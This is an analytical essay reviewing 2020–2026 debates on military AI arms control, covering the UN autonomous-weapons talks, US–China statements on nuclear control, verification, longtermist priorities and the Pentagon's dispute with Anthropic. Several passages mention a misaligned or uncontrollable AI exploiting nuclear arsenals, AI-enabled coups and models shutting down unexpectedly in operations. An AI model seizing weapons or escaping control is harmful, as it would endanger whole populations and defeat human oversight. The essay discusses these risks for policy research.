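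Habryka's best point was that some of the same people work on autonomous weapons and on advanced AI, so if they exaggerate or push for a bad rule on weapons, officials will have less reason to trust them when they ask for rules on AGI. He disliked the Future of Life Institute's viral videos for this reason. Aguirre's last reply was that leaving these weapons unregulated could end extremely badly, while a well-structured agreement would do mild harm at worst. This reply does not address Habryka's doubt that the agreement would be well structured.

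By the end, the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggests. Aguirre said that if he had to choose, a sensible treaty on powerful AI would clearly matter more than one on weapons. They still disagreed about whether working on the weapons treaty would make the AI treaty easier or harder to get, and neither side had evidence on that. The trust argument also applies to any campaign by these groups, including one about AGI.

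### Verification and cheating

Another reader pointed out to Aguirre that universities, farm drone makers and Amazon were developing the same navigation software as weapons companies. Aguirre conceded that nobody could keep such weapons from determined people forever, but he thought it would still make a huge difference if the major powers did not openly race to build them.

Civilian and military technology overlap even more in advanced AI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control is ill-suited to AGI. Two contributors, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, explain that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and needs facilities that outsiders can observe. Civilian and military AI, however, are often functionally identical, so inspectors could check either only by looking deep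 into a country's military and economic secrets. They call this an arms control "dead zone".

They suggest making military AI recognisable instead of trying to limit AI as a whole. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set standards for distinguishing military systems from civilian ones, such as watermarks that others could verify or distinct hardware. Companies would join to win government business and avoid losing access to valuable markets. The scheme could help states that want to reassure each other, but it would be less effective against a state that wanted to cheat, because that state could use an ordinary commercial model for military work and leave it unmarked.

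The contributors also disagree about whether slowing down, a common aim of proposals to limit AGI, would make the world safer. Miles Brundage thinks racing leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Sarah Kreps thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states can't tell how advanced their rivals are. She thinks a faster and more open race might therefore be more stable.

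Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. They expect the United States to obey any agreement, because its courts and institutions enforce treaties, and China to cheat. They also argue that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them. They think inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief or plan an email fraud with no visible change. (Dodge and Hochberg disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains this argument.) They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance as precedents. They want the United States and its allies to deny chips, chipmaking tools, software and expertise to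 China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating is serious, and the Soviet biological programme supports it better than some of their own examples. But their history is selective, leaving out agreements that have held, such as the ban on blinding lasers. They also omit Scharre and Lamberth's point that an agreement with some violators can still reduce harm. Dodge and Hochberg's alternative, export controls, has a verification problem too. They report that smugglers have allegedly misled suppliers about where restricted chips were going, and that Chinese organisations have sought access to such chips through cloud services. They call verifying a treaty impossible, but their alternative relies on the United States tracking chips well enough to enforce export controls. If it can learn to do that, it could use some of the same methods to check a treaty, although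 China would have to accept more intrusive inspections.

Their argument is strongest against broad limits on AI development, where a country that cheated could gain a lot. It is much weaker against a rule on nuclear launch, because the United States would give up nothing it wants by following the rule, even if China broke it.

### The UN talks

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to conclude a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by the end of 2026, as delegates recalled in UNODA's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. Support for negotiations grew as the deadline approached. In 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution that looked ahead to negotiations. Stop Killer Robots (2025) reported that 42 states said that September they were ready to negotiate from the existing draft. By August 2026, Stop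 Killer Robots (2026) put the number at more than 70.

The draft was vague at the most important point. ThePrint reported in March 2026 that it called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". Different armies could read that phrase very differently, and it is much less simple than "no gas". The chair of the talks, Robert in den Bosch, already expected states to miss the deadline.

They did miss it. Before the November conference in Geneva, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed negotiating a set of rules, ABC News reported. Løvold, who works for an organisation that wants a treaty, writes that a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two o'clock on the last night, the text still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past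 three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold also blames the United States for helping to weaken the text, but most of the specific objections he describes came from Russia.

If this was the easiest possible win, the result is discouraging for Aguirre's argument. One reason for the result is that any member of the forum can block a decision. Bode et al. (2023) had argued that a treaty was still possible if a group of states took the lead outside the forum. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) also discusses letting "smaller, informal, and like-minded groups" settle norms first, though this would make the rules more fragmented. Campaigners won bans on landmines and cluster munitions by leaving the consensus forum, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Several European countries have recently withdrawn from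 the landmine ban because they feel threatened by Russia. An outside treaty might create a norm that slowly influences the major powers, but it would not bind them in the meantime.

Moving negotiations to another forum would not reduce the weapons' military value. The war in Ukraine has given armies strong reasons to want drones that work without a pilot. Even a successful treaty would not have covered most of the routes to nuclear war that worry Maas.

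The failure in Geneva is weaker evidence about arms control for advanced AI than it may seem. A working autonomous weapon gives its owner an advantage, but an AI system that nobody can control endangers the country that built it. Rivals might therefore share an interest in preventing loss of control, even though they share no such interest in limiting drones. That interest would not stop them from racing for the military benefits of systems they believed they could control.

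### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Talks between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have produced more agreement. In November 2024, Biden and Xi stated that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. Neither government is known to have wanted to give AI that decision, so the statement probably reduced the danger only a little. Its main value may be as a clear public standard that other nuclear states could adopt.

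Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and the Chinese account called for AI to remain "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that month that no written statement released after the talks contained such an agreement. If Bessent's account is accurate, the commitment now extends well beyond nuclear launch, but "involved" could mean only that a person presses "confirm", as Pace's official does.

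The two governments had taken a more practical step in September, when the United States announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Such a channel is a confidence-building measure, which lowers the chance of war by mistake without requiring a treaty. Founders Pledge prefers such measures to a ban on autonomous weapons. They need little verification, and they avoid Dodge and Hochberg's main objection, because a channel for reporting incidents does not slow American research.

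These talks give Aguirre some support, since the two governments are discussing military uses and very advanced AI together, and the language of human control has spread from nuclear launch to AI in general. But the governments got this far without a treaty on autonomous weapons, and there is no evidence that the UN campaign helped. For researchers who care mostly about advanced AI, experience in US–China talks on nuclear risk and AI incidents now looks more relevant than another two years of autonomous weapons talks in Geneva.

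## Who should do this work, and how priorities have moved since 2020

Even people who think military AI is dangerous and that states could agree on some limits may want longtermists to leave the subject to others. The longtermist community is small, and a researcher who works on missile warning has less time to study how to control advanced AI.

### Reasons to leave it to others

The strongest reason is the size of the competing risk from advanced AI. In *The Precipice* (2020), a book that shaped longtermist priorities, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in ten from AI with goals that conflict with ours, and one in a thousand from nuclear war. If military AI made nuclear war 10% more likely, as Aguirre assumed, it would add one in 10,000 to the total existential risk. Cutting the risk from advanced AI from 10% to 9.99%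 would offset that increase.

Ord's figures are personal judgements, and the result depends on counting only existential catastrophes. A nuclear war that killed a billion people would not count if civilisation recovered. The calculation also leaves out how much one more person could achieve on either problem. An expert on submarines, for example, may have little to offer on the control of advanced AI.

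The two risks also overlap. Maas and his coauthors argued, in material they cut from their chapter for length, that existing arsenals would give a misaligned AI more ways to do harm. If so, keeping AI away from nuclear command would reduce both risks. A sceptic could reply that a system clever enough to take over an arsenal would probably find another weapon.

Militaries already use models from the companies developing advanced AI, so military AI is relevant to longtermists even if advanced AI arrives too soon for slow diplomacy to be a good use of a researcher's time. *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan 2026) reports that the Pentagon has given frontier AI tools to millions of its personnel. Under its AI strategy, officials are to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Many longtermists study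 alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and the Pentagon has decided to accept some alignment failures in exchange for speed.

Sceptics can also point out that defence institutes were studying AI and nuclear stability before longtermists showed much interest. Their staff know the weapons and the officials, and some can read classified material, so newcomers would need years to catch up.

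Close ties to armed forces can also damage research. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues warn that military funding can bring secrecy rules into university laboratories, limit what scientists publish and make it harder to work with foreign researchers. They also fear that military demand will push developers to release models too early, in classified settings where outsiders can't examine them. They still want AI researchers to help regulate AI weapons. They recommend that universities disclose military funding, keep civilian and military staff and models separate, and let students choose whether to do classified work.

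These safeguards would make it easier for researchers to advise on rules without helping to build weapons. They matter especially for arms control, because the experts who influenced the 1972 missile-defence treaty were able to share their reasoning with Soviet colleagues. Researchers who are not allowed to publish or to meet Chinese scientists freely would find it hard to do the same.

### What existing specialists leave uncovered

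Christian Ruhl (2022) made the fullest case that existing specialists are not enough. His report for Founders Pledge, *Risks from autonomous weapon systems and military AI*, came out in May 2022, a month before Maas and his coauthors posted their chapter. He gave three reasons why the subject remained neglected. The largest organisations concentrated on humanitarian questions. The few people who studied strategic risks had even less money. And the most popular remedy, a treaty banning killer robots, was not the most achievable one.

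Ruhl used "strategic risks" to mean effects on the chance of great-power war, nuclear war and accidents with advanced AI. Autonomous weapons could speed up decisions and make military systems more complex, and therefore more prone to accidents. Officers might trust a machine's output over their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias. Military competition could also lead states to neglect the safety of more advanced AI.

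Founders Pledge drew two principles from this for donors. Donors should focus on strategic risks, including nuclear stability. They should also work with the states most likely to build and use the weapons, perhaps starting with talks between two countries, before trying to include all states. The report therefore recommended paying for research on strategic risks and for confidence-building measures, which it said had a track record with militarily useful technologies.

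Ruhl's third reason is more a complaint about how campaigners spend their effort than evidence that they make too little. The other two are better evidence of neglect, and they support the modest conclusion that military AI should get more funding. They are a weaker argument for moving AI safety researchers into the field, because a donor can pay a nuclear scholar to study AI without any of those researchers changing jobs.

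The case for moving people into this work rests on their technical knowledge. Simmons-Edler and colleagues find AI experts underrepresented in debates about military AI, although many of the dangers come from how the models work. For example, a targeting model trained on images of many landscapes but tested only in temperate parts of Europe could fail in the tropics or East Asia. Its makers might not notice the weakness, because they can't fully see how the model reaches its decisions.

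The paper proposes a standing international group that would set tests for AI weapons and revise them as the technology changes. Governments would run the tests themselves, so they would not have to reveal secrets. The tests would help an army that wants reliable weapons, but rivals would have little reason to believe the results. The paper also calls for bans on AI that decides on nuclear launches and on "AI generals" that give orders to soldiers.

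*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, focuses on how rivals could verify each other's compliance. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI model will behave dangerously, and Fujimoto and Benz ask AI researchers to develop one.

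Fujimoto and Benz suggest starting with a study of limits on the computing power used for military AI. They suspect that computing power is more closely related to danger in military systems than in AI generally, but they offer no data. That link seems doubtful for drones, whose targeting software can run on small, cheap chips. It is more plausible for large models that advise commanders.

Work on military AI takes more than technical knowledge, as the defence analyst Paul Scharre explained in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good. Engineers can test a self-driving car on real roads, but they can't properly test a program that estimates the chance of a surprise nuclear attack, because there are no real cases to test it on. An AI researcher would see that problem at once. Scharre also described VRYAN, a Soviet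 system of the 1980s that looked for signs of an American attack, such as growing stocks of donated blood. The KGB judged its agents by how much information they brought in, so the agents fed the system bogus reports. Someone who knew the KGB would have been more likely to spot this problem than someone who knew only computers.

Maas and colleagues therefore ask each profession to learn from the others. Defence scholars should study how AI fails and work with arms companies on red lines and clearer procurement rules. Nuclear specialists should ask how AI will affect governments' reasons for keeping their arsenals, and whether the taboo on using nuclear weapons could grow into a "nuclear-AI taboo". Experts on AI and on military affairs should study how AI could lead to nuclear escalation. They also want researchers to keep monitoring autonomous weapons, including their possible use to deliver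 weapons of mass destruction.

This agenda lists topics but doesn't specify how many longtermists should work on them or what other work they should give up. Most of the topics require people who understand both AI and nuclear policy, and a community could train or hire a few such people without changing its main priorities.

### How attention has moved

There seem to be no public data on how much longtermist money or research time goes to military AI, and no repeated surveys or career rankings that would show a trend. The available evidence is a series of projects and publications, which shows that interest has grown but not by how much.

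Funding for this work came early. In October 2022, *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* (Ruhl, 2022) listed autonomous weapons, great-power war and weaknesses in nuclear command among the new fund's subjects. Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?*, published four years after Ruhl's first report, credits the fund with supporting US–China dialogues on AI before Biden and Xi made their 2024 statement on nuclear launch. It describes the expense as "coffee, crullers, and conference rooms" and gives no amounts.

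Founders Pledge presents the statement as the product of years of such work. Unofficial talks may have helped the two governments find wording they could both accept, but the fact that the talks came before the statement does not prove that they mattered.

Some longtermists came to military AI through concern about coups. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that would-be dictators have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate. If machines replaced enough of them, a small group could seize power without their help. This fits the longtermist worry that one group could gain power permanently, and the danger does not depend on nuclear war or a million deaths. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wanted AI companies to forbid help with coups, including in their government contracts.

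80,000 Hours published its interview with Scharre in December 2025. Scharre, who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, thinks fighting could become too fast for people to direct, though probably over decades. He fears a "flash war", similar to the sudden market crashes that trading algorithms can cause. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices swing too far, but he sees no good way to pause a war. He considers a total ban on autonomous weapons unrealistic. The interview brought these concerns to people choosing careers, but it doesn't show that 80,000 Hours ranks work on them above work on advanced AI.

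Meanwhile, security scholars were moving towards the longtermists' subject. Kreps and colleagues wrote their 2025 papers on the AGI race for a University of Pennsylvania institute and a RAND programme on the geopolitics of AGI. In April 2026 the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies brought more than 100 people from governments, universities, weapons laboratories and AI companies to Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the risks of genetic engineering in 1975.

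*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) explains why arms-control experts now want to work with AI companies. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, and negotiators at that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft. Companies can change what their models do much faster than states can agree on a treaty. After a first meeting, the organisers issued seven principles, one of which would keep decisions to use nuclear weapons under meaningful human control. They plan a second meeting for April 2027.

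Some companies are hiring people for this work. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes, But AI Companies Are Not Answering* (Sofi, 2026) cites an Anthropic advertisement for a policy manager for chemical weapons and high-yield explosives. But Shaw and colleagues say that few people are qualified and competition for them is strong. Their account weakens the claim that existing institutions already have the necessary experts, at least where the work requires knowledge of both weapons and AI. It also means that when a company hires an expert, an arms-control institute may lose one.

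Maas himself has not made military AI his main subject. Since 2022 he has worked mostly on international institutions for AI, international law and technological restraint. Much of that work could apply to military AI, but it is closer to the community's usual concerns than the chapter was.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 a contract dispute drew far more attention to military AI than any research paper had. Sullivan reports that in mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and months of negotiation failed. By 26 February the Pentagon had given the company an ultimatum (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). The next day it labelled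 Anthropic a national security risk. Less than 24 hours later, the US military reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude as it began operations in Iran.

Anthropic accepts some military work. It said that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights, but it objected to autonomous weapons because AI was not yet reliable enough, which better technology could change. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) uses records obtained through a lawsuit to show close ties between the military and all four companies, including Anthropic.

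Defence secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and Hegseth's order that military contractors stop doing business with the company.

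On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. The majority took seriously Hegseth's warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the Pentagon had already been preparing to move all its classified AI work to other suppliers by October.

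Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). On 20 November, with the request still pending, Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). The company is still shut out of military contracts.

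People who distrust military ties can take the dispute as a warning. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, and the Pentagon turned to other suppliers. One company's limits are therefore a weak substitute for a law. But the dispute also supports the case for involving technical researchers. Anthropic says the models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, and Hegseth says safety limits could make them fail in battle. Both claims are partly about how models behave, which researchers could test if they had access.

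### More attention has not brought agreement

Some prominent people in AI safety now want their own country to have strong AI weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang, treats such weapons as essential to national strength. It also proposes a form of deterrence in which a state that tries to dominate through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Fujimoto and Benz call this a prominent example of arms control, though it relies on threats and rivals could practise it without agreeing on any limit.

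Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum reject the strategy's outlook, which also conflicts with Aguirre's hope that a treaty on autonomous weapons would prepare governments to cooperate on advanced AI. Dodge and Hochberg, who want the United States to stay ahead, oppose any AI arms control. All of them take military AI seriously, so persuading more people that it matters would not settle what those people should work for.

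The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large AI companies, complains that the safety debate leaves out war. That is no longer true of the whole debate, but much of the new work concerns nuclear escalation or future systems, and much less concerns wars in which armies already use AI. Sullivan writes that AI tools helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. He argues that civilian deaths could rise sharply even if every target were lawful, because the law requires armies to weigh expected civilian harm for each strike but sets no limit on the total. Longtermists may have reason to leave that problem to humanitarian lawyers, but the lawyers would need much of the technical help that AI researchers could provide.

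Arms-control scholars who want to work with AI companies do not necessarily share the longtermists' main fear either. Shaw and colleagues call one side of the AI debate "doomerism" and think most nuclear and biological dangers from AI may lie between "extinction speculation" and terrorists building a bomb in a cave.
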